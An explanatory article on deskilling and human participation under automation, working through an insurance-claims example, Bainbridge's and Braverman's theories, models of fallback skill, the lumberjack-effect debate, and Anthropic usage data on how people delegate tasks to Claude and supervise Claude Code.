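# Deskilling and Visible Human Participation as Limits on Delegating Tasks to Automation

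## Assistance, delegation, automation and the loss of skill

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse. In the study of automation, it refers to what happens when a machine takes over people's work: they stop practising it and eventually can no longer do it well on their own. People often don't mind losing a skill, such as extracting square roots by hand, but the loss becomes a problem when they have to check the machine's results or take over when it fails, because both tasks require the lost skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial control rooms in 1983, and the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) has extended the concern to doctors, programmers, accountants and clerks.

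Two kinds of limit might contain the problem. One keeps human participation visible to others and in proportion to what is at stake, and the other keeps people practicing their skills. Judging either requires knowing how much of the work the machine does, which everyday language describes poorly. "AI-assisted" can refer to a tool that underlines a date in a document or one that writes the entire decision. More strictly, *assistance* means that the machine contributes to a task that a person still carries out and decides. *Delegation* means that a person hands a whole task or decision to the machine and keeps, at most, the right to check or stop it. *Full automation* means that the task runs from start to finish with no person acting on individual cases.

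### An insurance officer and a claims system

An insurance officer, for example, might handle household claims for water damage. The policy covers a burst pipe but excludes a slow leak that the owner could have noticed. Each file holds photographs, a plumber's report, an invoice and the customer's account of what happened. Working alone, the officer reads everything, determines how the water escaped, decides whether the policy covers the damage and how much to pay, writes the letter and releases the money.

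The insurer first installs a system that highlights facts: the day the customer noticed damp, the plumber's words "long-standing corrosion", an invoice that does not match the sum claimed. The officer still weighs these facts, decides and writes. She gets less practice at searching, including noticing when something is missing from a file. Some of this searching is drudgery, but Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a paper on diagnostic software for doctors, counts filtering information and deciding where to direct attention among the skills that professionals need to keep, and warns that designers can easily mistake them for avoidable burden.

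An upgrade then adds a recommendation to reject the claim as a gradual leak, with reasons. She still decides, but she now starts from an answer and works back to the evidence. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that tools of this type often automate a person's analysis when the designers meant only to support it, and that reasoning backwards from an output can introduce bias. If she reads the file and forms a view before she looks at the recommendation, she practises nearly everything she did before, whereas looking at the recommendation first gives her practice in judging somebody else's argument, even though she may reach the same decision either way.

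Next the system drafts the whole decision, including the letter and payment, and the officer approves or edits it. She no longer has to put her reasons into her own words, though doing so tends to expose gaps in them. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, relay an example from medical training in which a second-year resident had a "flawless" AI-written clinical note but struggled to explain its reasoning when asked. The officer now practises only proofreading and whatever checking she chooses to do.

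Then the insurer changes the default so that the system sends its decision after 24 hours unless the officer stops it. Previously, nothing happened until she acted, but now a decision she ignores goes out as if she had approved it. She does not read most files, and her remaining skill is triage, guessing from a list of summaries which few to open.

Finally, the system pays or refuses claims without her. She may still watch monthly totals and adjust the rules, which is real work, but someone who has never settled a claim could do it competently.

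The same software can be used for assistance or delegation. An officer who reads the file and rewrites half the draft is receiving assistance, while a colleague who just clicks "approve" on the same draft has delegated the decision, whatever the job description says. People move from the first habit to the second partly because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Greengrass divides it into errors of omission and commission. The officer commits an error of omission when she overlooks a forged invoice because the system did not highlight it, and an error of commission when she abandons her own correct judgement in favour of a wrong recommendation.

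*Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) sorts such arrangements by who leads, with two mixed forms between "human only" and "AI only". With a "machine in the loop", the person does most of the task and the AI offers help. With a "human in the loop", the person has the weaker role, although the phrase sounds like a guarantee of human control. The AI performs the task and asks the person for suggestions or confirmation.

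### Levels and functions of automation

Engineers had a graded scale for these arrangements decades before insurers needed one. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely operated underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. Poor visibility and delayed signals were reasons to hand short routines to a computer. With one experimental arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an operator could record the movements for taking a nut off a bolt, replay them by pressing a button, and take back control by pulling on the control stick. Researchers in this field distinguished sharing control, where person and computer work on the same task at the same time, from trading it, where one hands the task to the other. Assistance and delegation differ in much the same way.

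Sheridan and Verplank's scale has ten levels. At level 1 the human does everything. In the wording that later writers usually quote, the computer offers a full set of options (2), narrows them to a few (3), suggests one (4), carries out its suggestion if the human approves (5), or carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a set time (6). At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first and then informs the human always (7), on request (8), or when its own rules call for a report (9). At level 10 it acts without regard to the human.

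The scale orders the later versions of the claims system, but the earliest does not fit well because it highlights facts rather than offering options. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) solved this problem in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* by dividing a task into four functions, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice.

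A system can therefore be highly automated in one respect and hardly at all in another, and an insurer might build one that way for ordinary reasons. Fetching a policy, a weather record and an invoice is routine, and so is sending a payment. Deciding whether a leak was "sudden" calls for judgement on incomplete evidence, and a wrongful refusal may do serious harm. The insurer could fully automate the fetching and paying and leave everything between to the officer, who would have less to do but would keep practising the hardest part. Another insurer might automate only the analysis and the choice, and employ her to gather documents and telephone customers with the result. She would be busy all day but would get no practice in judging claims. A single measure of how automated each office is would miss the difference that matters most for her skill.

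| Arrangement | Level on the 1978 scale | Functions that the system performs | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights facts | No clear match | Gathering and some analysis | Assistance |
| Recommends a decision | 4 | Gathering and analysis; proposes a choice | Assistance, if the officer really decides |
| Drafts the decision for approval | 5 | All four, once the officer approves | Assistance or delegation, depending on her check |
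| Decides unless stopped | 6 | All four, subject to her veto | Delegation |
| Decides alone | 7 to 10 | All four | Full automation |

### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

In medical education, *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) distinguishes the loss of existing skills (deskilling), the failure to develop essential ones (never-skilling), and the reinforcement of incorrect behaviour through the AI's errors or bias (mis-skilling). The terms also apply readily to the claims office.

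Suppose the officer has twenty years' experience but, after three years of approving drafts, can no longer tell a burst joint from a slow leak in a photograph. She has been deskilled. A trainee who joined after the system arrived may be equally unable to tell, but he never had the skill, because the system did the work that would have taught him. This is never-skilling, which Natali (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, calls "upskilling inhibition". Now suppose the system wrongly treats any mention of corrosion as proof of a gradual leak. An officer who sees hundreds of such refusals may absorb the rule and apply it herself, without the system, to a corroded pipe that burst in a single night. This is mis-skilling, and it can happen to a novice or a veteran. Tsim and colleagues describe it as a flawed competence that passes for genuine learning. That makes it hard for the officer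 to notice, because she is sure of her answer, whereas the trainee may well know that he can't judge the photograph.

The remedies presumably differ too. Someone who once had the skill may need only practice, someone who never had it needs teaching, and someone who learned an error has to unlearn it first.

Some changes in people's skills are not harmful. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, a 2026 perspective article, describes two more favourable paths alongside the harmful ones: people may spend the effort they save on harder judgements, or their core competence may shift from memorising to validating and adapting what the machine produces. An officer who forgets the standard wording of a refusal letter but gets better at interviewing distressed customers has probably gained more than they have lost.

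### Why assisted work hides the loss, and what can reveal it

An insurer that wants to know whether its officers are losing skill will naturally look at their decisions. A little arithmetic shows why this fails. Let *a* be the share of claims on which the system's draft is right, and *c* the share of wrong drafts that the officer catches and corrects. If she never spoils a correct draft, the share of correct decisions leaving the office is

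*a* + (1 − *a*) × *c*.

In the first year the system is right on 95% of claims and the officer catches 60% of its errors, so 98% of decisions are correct. Three years later the supplier has improved the system to 97.5%, and the officer catches only 20% of the errors. The office still gets 98% of decisions right, although the share of errors she catches has fallen by two thirds. Without the improvement, accuracy would have fallen only to 96%, which a manager could easily attribute to a run of difficult claims.

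Never-skilling is just as hard to detect, since a trainee who approves every draft without reading it will score 97.5%. Mis-skilling can be even harder to detect, because if auditors use the system's answers as their answer key, an error the officer learned from the system counts as a correct decision. Greengrass draws on research on learning to make the general point that performance with assistance is a poor guide to what a person has learned. The effort that slows someone down at the time can also make the learning last, and assistance may remove that effort.

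The alternative is to measure *unaided performance*, or how well a person does the task without the machine. Greengrass proposes such "AI-off" tests for clinicians. The insurer could switch the system off and give its officers fifty old claims with known correct outcomes. Suppose they averaged 84% on such a test before the system arrived and average 76% now. The eight-point fall may be due to deskilling, a harder second test, changes in policy wording, or less effort by the officers. A comparison group helps account for much of this uncertainty. If officers at a branch that never received the system went from 84% to 82% on the same two tests, then two of the eight points would probably have been lost anyway, and the other six may be due to the system. This inference depends on the branches being similar, so the strongest design assigns the system to branches at random.

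Trainees have no earlier score, so the examiner has to compare people who learned the job with the system to similar people who learned it without. To find mis-skilling, the examiner also has to look at which answers are wrong. If the officers who used the system refuse claims for corroded pipes far more often than the others do, they have probably picked up its fault.

A poor score on the first morning without the system may reflect working habits more than lost ability. Greengrass gives the example of a clinician who is used to step-by-step prompts and, once they are gone, still reasons one step at a time without planning ahead. A second test after some weeks of unaided work would help to distinguish habit from lost ability. The score also measures only *fallback skill*, the human ability that the insurer relies on when the machine fails or is withdrawn, and not the service that customers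 receive on a normal day. For customers, 98% correct with the system is better than 84% without it.

### Nominal, visible and proportionate participation

A test shows what an officer can do, but not what she did on a particular claim, where her participation may have been real or only nominal. Legal tests of human involvement rely on much the same distinction.

*Nominal participation* means that a person formally approves a result but has no real influence on it. For example, the officer approves three hundred drafts in an hour, and her name appears on every letter.

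*Visible participation* means that others can tell what a person examined, changed or decided, not only that she signed off. For example, the file records that she read the plumber's report, raised the payment by $400 and gave her reason.

*Proportionate participation* means matching the amount and kind of human involvement to a task's stakes, reversibility and uncertainty. For example, the system settles an $80 claim for a stained rug by itself, while an officer decides any refusal that would leave a family without a habitable home. Holmberg and colleagues take a similar view of automation levels, and accept that high automation with minimal human involvement can be beneficial where the stakes are low or time is short.

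Human participation can be visible but out of proportion to what the task requires. An officer who spends twenty minutes on the stained rug and documents every step leaves a thorough record, but nobody needed her to do that work.

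## Theories of why automation erodes the skill it relies on

In the claims example, the insurer bought a system that settles claims well, and its officers became worse at judging a leak as an unintended side effect. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why designers should expect this side effect. She was writing about industrial process control, in which a computer runs the plant while an operator watches.

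### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator with the rest, which Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks." The operator usually monitors the automatic system while it handles routine cases, and takes over or calls somebody more experienced when a rare fault occurs.

Monitoring an automated process and taking over from the automation both require skill. An operator who takes over may have to move the process from one level to another by hand. Experienced operators do this smoothly with few adjustments, whereas beginners make the output swing around the target. The operator also has to work out what went wrong, which requires knowing how the process behaves, because no book of procedures covers every fault. Monitoring requires knowing what the plant should be doing in order to notice when it does something else.

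Skill needs practice. Without it, physical skills lose their timing, and the less often people use knowledge, the harder it is to recall. Bainbridge adds that this knowledge develops only through use and feedback, so a classroom course can't simply supply it. Before automation, operators got this practice from routine cases. Without those cases, experienced operators may become beginners again. If the plant then responds unexpectedly to an adjustment, they will struggle to tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged the adjustment.

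People also take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual, but automation has left them with less. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge separates skill from the operator's current picture of what the process is doing, which is lost more quickly. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture. Operators who have only been watching may lack it however skilled they are, and if they have to act at once, they act on very little information. Telling them to watch harder won't help much, because in experiments Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep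 a log is a classic remedy, but people can write down numbers without noticing them, so a completed log is evidence only of nominal participation.

The argument applies only where people need fallback skill, which is when a failure leaves time to act but stopping is dangerous or expensive, as it is for an aircraft in flight. If a plant can shut down simply and cheaply, nobody needs to take over, and Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown. If a failure unfolds within seconds, no human can respond in time, and only another automatic device will help.

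The premise about practice has exceptions too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' skill at operations and problem solving. A likely reason is that the students still had to decide what to calculate. Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI might break this pattern because it takes over composition as well as storage and arithmetic, but they call that a hypothesis with limited support. Bainbridge's conclusion about any given task therefore depends on whether the automated cases were the ones that maintained the skill.

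### Braverman and the division of work

Nine years before Bainbridge, Harry Braverman, a coppersmith turned publisher, attributed deskilling instead to how managers divide work. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), he argued that a craft worker both plans a job and carries it out. Following the engineer Frederick Taylor, managers moved the planning into an office and left workers with short, prescribed tasks that lower-paid people could learn quickly and supervisors could control. New machines made this easier but were not essential. One of Braverman's examples is the numerically controlled machine tool, which cuts metal by following a coded program. A skilled machinist could learn to write the program, but it was cheaper for the employer to split the work between a programmer and a machine-minder.

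Braverman mainly described the skill a job demands, while Bainbridge mainly described the skill a person retains, so their accounts lead to different predictions. In Bainbridge's account, skill fades gradually after the machine arrives in anyone who stops practising, including well-paid experts whose employers want them to stay skilled. In Braverman's account, the loss comes from redesigning the job and can happen without any new machine. It falls on the people who carry out instructions, while those who write them may gain. Braverman's account also implies that pay should fall as cheaper workers become able to do the job. Bainbridge noticed that this fall could be delayed, because operators whose jobs had shrunk to monitoring insisted on high pay as "the remaining symbol" of their old status.

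Comparing two workshops with identical machine tools, one where machinists write the programs and one where hired programmers do, could help to separate the accounts. Braverman's account implies that the machinists in the second workshop would lose far more skill. Bainbridge's implies that even the machinists who write programs would lose some of their feel for cutting by hand, although they would keep practising how to plan a job. *Computerized Manufacturing Automation*, a 1984 report for the US Congress, is closer to Braverman here, concluding that programmable machines could improve factory work if employers used them in ways that gave workers variety and decisions to make.

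Some events fit either account. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, partly because it assures them that they could take over. A follower of Braverman would probably see workers taking back control of their jobs. The two processes can also reinforce each other. Once the claims officers' judgement has faded through disuse, the insurer may decide that the job needs only a cheaper clerk and stop hiring anyone who would learn to judge a claim.

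### A toy model of practice and decay

Bainbridge gave no equations, but a toy model with invented numbers can illustrate how her premises combine. Let *S* be a person's skill, between 0 and 1, and suppose that it is also the chance that she rescues a case when the machine fails. Let *p* be the share of cases that people do by hand. In each period, practice closes some of the gap between her present skill and full skill, while disuse removes some of the skill she has:

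change in *S* = *g* × *p* × (1 − *S*) − *d* × (1 − *p*) × *S*

Here *g*, the gain from practice, is 0.10, and *d*, the rate of decay, is 0.05. Skill settles where gain and loss balance:

*S* = *gp* / (*gp* + *d*(1 − *p*))

If people do 20% of cases by hand, skill settles at 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.04), or about 0.33. If they do 5%, it settles at about 0.10.

The decline takes time. If a veteran has a skill of 1 and a trainee has a skill of 0 when the share drops to 5%, then after 13 periods the veteran is at about 0.54 and the trainee at about 0.05. An employer who tested only veterans would badly overestimate the next generation's skill. In 1983 Bainbridge reported a similar concern about automated plants, which were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators.

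Now suppose the machine improves, so that its failures drop from 10 to 1 per 100 cases and the share of manual work falls from 20% to 5%. Before the change, once skill has settled, people fail to rescue two thirds of the 10 failures, or about 6.7 per 100 cases. After it, they fail to rescue roughly nine tenths of a single failure, or about 0.9 per 100. They handle each failure much worse, but far fewer cases end badly, so the deskilling is worth accepting unless each remaining failure does more than about seven times as much harm as before. That could happen if the better machine prevents the minor faults but not the disastrous ones.

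A small improvement in the machine would not offset the loss of skill. If failures had fallen only from 10 to 8 per 100 while people lost the same amount of skill, unrescued failures would have risen to about 7.2 per 100.

The employer could also install the better machine and still have people do 20% of cases by hand. Unrescued failures would then fall from about 0.9 to 0.67 per 100 cases. The fifteen extra manual cases would therefore prevent about a quarter of one failure, and people would make their own mistakes on those fifteen. The extra work seems hard to justify for household insurance but might be worthwhile for a nuclear reactor.

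The model makes two optimistic assumptions about the human fallback, that a failure is no harder to handle than a routine case and that people notice every failure. Bainbridge doubted both. Automatic control can even hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control.

### The economics of fallback skill

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models how much a profit-seeking firm would invest in manual work it doesn't strictly need, to keep a worker skilled in case its AI system fails. The model separates the AI's *capability*, meaning how good its output is when it works, from its *reliability*, meaning how often it works. The firm chooses the worker's *engagement*, the extent to which it routes work through her, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because she is less productive than the working AI, more engagement lowers today's output toward her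 own level. But it also leaves her more skilled in the next period, when the AI may fail and the firm gets only what she can produce alone.

In this model she learns best from a mixture of working alongside a functioning system and filling in when it fails. Let π be the chance that the AI fails, γ the rate at which her skill erodes and φ the rate at which she learns. The engagement that holds her skill steady is then

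*h* = γ / (φπ + γ).

Singh and colleagues use γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5 in one of their examples. With these values, the firm must set engagement at about 0.57 if the AI fails 45% of the time, but at 0.92 if it fails 5% of the time. Greater reliability therefore makes skill harder to preserve while also reducing the firm's need for it. The toy model lacked this effect because its skill depended only on the share of manual work.

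If workers cannot change employer, the firm sets a target skill level and engages each worker just enough to reach it, or to get as close as they can. The least skilled workers get the most engagement, because they have the most room to improve and what they learn raises their wages the least. The firm lowers the target when it expects fewer AI failures. Expecting a more capable AI does not change the target, because the worker's skill affects next period's output only when the AI is down.

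When workers can move between two firms, both firms pay the same market wage for a given skill, so they compete by offering jobs that build more of it. Firms often gain most by attracting workers just below the AI's level, because engaging them reduces output only slightly and extra skill is worth most to them in the labour market. The pattern can therefore reverse, so that the most skilled workers get the practice and the least skilled rely on the machine. With mobility, greater AI capability raises engagement in the final period, while greater reliability can raise or lower it.

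Mobility also lets workers take their skills to other firms. Singh and colleagues find that when workers respond only weakly to the chance to learn, firms invest no more in skill than a firm whose workers cannot leave, and usually less. This agrees with the economist Gary Becker's 1962 argument that a firm cannot recover the cost of training that is useful to every employer. In one numerical example with two identical firms, one engages its worker fully and the other not at all. The second earns more per worker, 7.73 against 7.47, because it later draws on skill that the first paid to build. If most firms in an industry tried to follow the second, they could run down the skill that all of them rely on.

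These results concern the direction of incentives, and some depend on strong assumptions. Singh and colleagues assume that workers who are already as good as the AI keep their skill whatever happens. This excludes the case central to Bainbridge's argument, the expert who loses skill while monitoring a machine. They also model a failure only as lost output for the firm, leaving out harms such as injured patients or crashed aircraft.

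*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models people who look for errors alongside an automated checker. Human skill in the model catches some errors even while the checker works. A better checker makes that skill less valuable during those periods, so an organisation that minimises its costs maintains less of it. In the paper's numerical illustration, an organisation with the most informative checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for one with the least informative. When the checker first fails, detection falls to 21.5% in the first organisation and 75.0% in the second. Both then start rebuilding human skill, and the gap narrows to 6 percentage points within ten periods.

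The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because the better checker lowers their total expected cost. Singh and colleagues describe a similar result by Caosun and Aral, the "augmentation trap", in which even a forward-looking decision-maker can rationally adopt AI in a way that leads to long-run skill loss. This choice may be reasonable for an organisation that bears all the harm from missed errors, but many bear only part of it. Gan and Gan calculate the share of harm below which an organisation stops investing in skill at all. In their illustration, that share is 6.1%, or 3.4% where interruptions tend to last.

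Planning to retrain people after the machine fails is a weak substitute for keeping a reserve of skill. Gan and Gan calculate that if new training takes four periods to have any effect and people lose 10% of their skill each period, an organisation that needs a skill level of 1 throughout must start with 1.372. Three rounds of loss reduce that to 1 before the training helps.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

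Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have tested a related idea called the lumberjack effect (the higher the tree, the harder it falls). More automation should improve performance while it works and make matters worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the main evidence for this effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. It is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, led by Onnasch. The studies compared different degrees of automation, where a higher degree means that the machine performs more of the four functions (gathering, analysing, choosing and acting) or needs less human involvement to perform them.

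The meta-analysis measured rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. The degree of automation had a correlation of +0.51 with routine performance and −0.34 with performance after the automation broke down, which nine of the studies had measured. People also tended to be less aware of what was going on when the automation did more. The trade-off looked sharpest in six studies that compared systems that only analyse information with systems that also choose an action. In those studies, the correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown, although the second figure is fragile because it comes from so few studies. In the claims office, this is the difference between highlighting facts and recommending a decision.

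This supports only part of Bainbridge's argument. All but four of the studies used students, most of whom presumably had no long-standing skill to lose. When the automation broke down, they probably lacked the current picture of the task that Bainbridge described, which can be lost within a session. Showing that skills erode over months or years requires other evidence, such as tests of pilots' unaided flying.

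Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews, who carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator with different degrees of automation. The crews' awareness of the situation rose with more automation, contrary to the prediction. The expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning warned designers against applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

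Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that same year. Their most serious objection is that the automation in the experiment, a computer system that guided crews through procedures, never broke down or gave wrong advice. The "failure" was a valve in the plant that did not close. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, and a working system may well help a crew deal with a broken valve. Wickens and colleagues also object that the test of awareness covered which readings mattered but not their current values, that the experiment did not measure routine performance, and that eight crews per condition may have been too few to detect a difference. They add that the crews' own ratings did point to the problems that the lumberjack effect predicts.

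Jamieson and Skraaning answered in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. In another exchange, they had argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable, so researchers should develop principles by studying complex work directly. *Impact of automation*, an experiment on rail signalling, gives them some support. Signallers reported lower workload as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted conditions, and performance varied least between signallers at the highest level of automation.

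Wickens and colleagues are right that a stuck valve is a poor test of what happens when the automation itself fails. But plants also break down while their computers keep working, and the nuclear result is still evidence for more automation in such emergencies. An insurer faces the same two situations. Its officers may handle a suspicious claim better with the system running, yet be unable to settle an ordinary one when the system fails.

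## Usage data and surveys on how far people hand over whole tasks

Bainbridge began with plants that engineers had already automated, and in Singh and colleagues' model the firm decides how much work its employee keeps. Many people now make that choice themselves each time they ask a chatbot for something. If assistance tends to turn into delegation, their requests should shift over the months from asking for help with a task to asking for the finished result.

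Much of the public evidence on how far people hand over whole tasks to AI comes from Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. Since February 2025 it has published several editions of its Economic Index, a study of how people use Claude. The figures cover one company's customers, and the company has a commercial interest in them, but they are based on what people did rather than what they reported in a survey.

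### How the Economic Index classifies conversations

Anthropic takes a random sample of conversations, and a Claude model reads them and sorts them into five types, though a few fit none. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) groups two of the types as *automation*. In a directive conversation, the user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, the user hands over the task but reports back as needed, for example by asking for a more casual version of an email. The other three types, grouped as *augmentation*, are working on a task together over several rounds, asking for an explanation, and asking for comments on one's own work.

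Directive conversations come closest to delegation, but they are an imprecise measure of it. If a claims officer pastes in a plumber's report and asks for a summary, the conversation is directive, even though she still decides the claim. If she asks for ten rounds of changes to the tone of a refusal letter, the conversation counts as collaborative, even if she never checks the letter's facts. The classification also leaves out what happens after the conversation ends, when she may check the summary line by line or forward it unread.

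A highly automated task may require little judgement from Claude. Anthropic (2026) gives the example of a request to translate a paragraph into French. A rise in directive conversations could therefore mean that people hand over more decisions, or only that they send more small tasks.

### Chat data from December 2024 to February 2026

The table gives the shares for Claude's chat product in three of the samples.

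| Conversations from | Directive | All automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 and January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |

Over the first eight months, the directive share rose by twelve percentage points and automation overtook augmentation for the first time, which looks like a drift toward delegation. Appel and colleagues suggested that users might be growing more confident about delegating, that the user base might have changed, or that better models needed fewer corrections. Coding requests fit the last explanation, since the share of tasks creating new code roughly doubled, from 4.1% to 8.6%, while debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. If better models are the reason, users may be checking Claude's work as carefully as ever. When Claude gets an email right the first time, a conversation that would have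 taken several rounds becomes directive, however closely the user reads the result.

By November much of the rise in automation had reversed. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as file creation and memory that persists between conversations, had encouraged people to collaborate. It still thought the underlying trend was towards automation, because the November figures remained above those of the previous January. In February 2026 augmentation rose slightly again, to 53%, according to the trade news site PPC Land.

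Some of this movement may come from changes in the model used to classify conversations. Anthropic classified the August conversations with a newer Claude model than it had used for the previous edition. When Appel and colleagues ran the August sample through the older model, directive use still rose, but automation came out at 45% instead of 49%. Automation fell by the same four points between August and November, when Anthropic changed classifiers again. The directive share swung by more, probably too much for the classifier alone to explain.

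The mix of tasks also changed. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% in chat and rose by 14% in the programming interface, which also carries traffic from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If people move delegated tasks from chat to a coding agent, chat's directive share can fall even though they delegate as much as before. Suppose people bring 100 tasks a week to chat and hand over 40 of them outright. If they move 15 of those 40 to a coding agent, chat keeps 25 directive tasks out of 85, and its directive share falls from 40% to 29%. This can't fully explain the shift back to collaboration in November, because that shift appeared across a broad range of occupations.

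### Business use

Companies can also build Claude into their own software through its programming interface (API). The Index found far more automation in API use, at 77% in August 2025 and about three quarters in November. In the November sample, 64% of API records were directive, twice the share in chat.

The method exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Each API record is a single prompt and its response, so a person's correction in the next message appears as a separate record. Some correction clearly has value. Claude rated 49% of API tasks and 67% of chat tasks as successful, and Anthropic thinks the difference may be partly because people can clarify and change course in a conversation.

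In the February 2026 sample, automation in the API fell sharply. PPC Land attributes this to a change in how workflows are classified. Anthropic notes that Claude Code, by then a large part of the traffic, splits a coding job into many small calls, and the classifier labels each call as a distinct task. The fall is therefore weak evidence that businesses had started to delegate less, especially since sales outreach and automated trading, both heavily automated, each at least doubled their share over the same three months. The sales outreach included researching potential customers and drafting cold emails.

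Delegation through an API can happen without a gradual change in habits. A developer decides once that software will sort every incoming email, and the clerk who used to do it has no say. This is closer to Braverman's account, in which managers redesign the job, than to one in which workers gradually stop checking.

### Experienced users of chat

An average over all conversations can't show how any one person changes. Anthropic came closer in March 2026 by comparing people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The long-standing users were 8.7 percentage points less likely to simply hand Claude an instruction, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, and more likely to work on a task over several rounds. This runs against Anthropic's suggestion a year earlier that automated use might be typical of experienced, sophisticated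 users. The long-standing users' success rate was also about 4 percentage points higher, after Anthropic controlled for the task, the model, the type of use and the country.

This is evidence against drift, but it is not very strong. Anthropic compared different people in the same week rather than following the same people over time. Early adopters may always have worked this way, and those who got little from Claude had already left. Someone who has learned to send routine jobs to a coding agent and keep chat for harder problems would also look more collaborative in chat while delegating more overall.

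### The same task in different products

The June 2026 edition looked at that difference between products. Anthropic changed its method again, sampling continuously each day instead of using one-week samples and grouping chat with Cowork, a product for longer-running tasks, so the new figures do not continue the earlier series. The edition compared chat and Cowork together with Claude Code, where Claude reads files, edits them and runs commands in long stretches of work. A classifier rated how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme).

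Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork for 26 of the 31 kinds of output compared, with an average gap of 0.37 points. About a third of the gap came from differences in the work people brought to each product. The rest, roughly 0.25 points, came from people delegating more in Claude Code when the work was the same. Blog posts are the most striking example. People made similar requests, but the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a post took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt.

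Anthropic concludes that this gap probably depends more on the product than on the model. Opus, Anthropic's stronger class of model, ran 54% of Claude Code sessions and only 10% of the other conversations, but the gap was still 0.26 points among conversations that used the mid-range Sonnet model. The product may matter because a chat product returns a draft and waits for the writer to read it and decide what to change, while an agent carries on until it has finished or needs the user's input.

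Users choose their product, however, and someone who wants a finished post with no further effort may open Claude Code for that reason. Only random assignment could separate the effect of the design from users' preferences. The number of prompts is also an imperfect measure of how much a user contributes, since a single prompt may contain a careful outline and 13 rounds may all be requests to make the post shorter. The average difference is modest, at a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, even though the contrast between the blog posts looks large.

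Users can be more involved in tasks where Claude also produces more output. Anthropic compared tasks from the best-paid and worst-paid thirds of occupations, using work conversations in chat and Cowork. On tasks from the best-paid third, Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn and users took 1.53 times as many turns.

### Coding agents and the change in oversight

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could switch to full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude during its work more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten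 sessions.

A sceptic could read this as people giving up oversight. The share of sessions in which users did not review individual actions doubled, and even experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted. The Decoder leaned towards this reading, observing that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

Anthropic instead interprets the rise in interruptions as a change in how users supervise Claude. Beginners who approve every step can stop a mistake by refusing permission, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude run and step in when something looks wrong. If this is right, interruptions partly replace approvals, and their rise is a sign that people are still watching.

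The reasons people gave for interrupting Claude, or that Claude inferred from the session, only partly support this. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, as a supervisor would. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Deciding between the two readings would require knowing what share of serious mistakes people caught under each method, which neither the approval rate nor the interruption rate measures.

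It is also unclear how much of the change was caused by experience. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been keen to delegate from the start. Others may have disliked the default all along and taken a while to change it.

People may intervene less often because they have less reason to. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. Most handovers were also brief, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. The growth was in the longest one in a thousand turns, which went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January before falling back somewhat.

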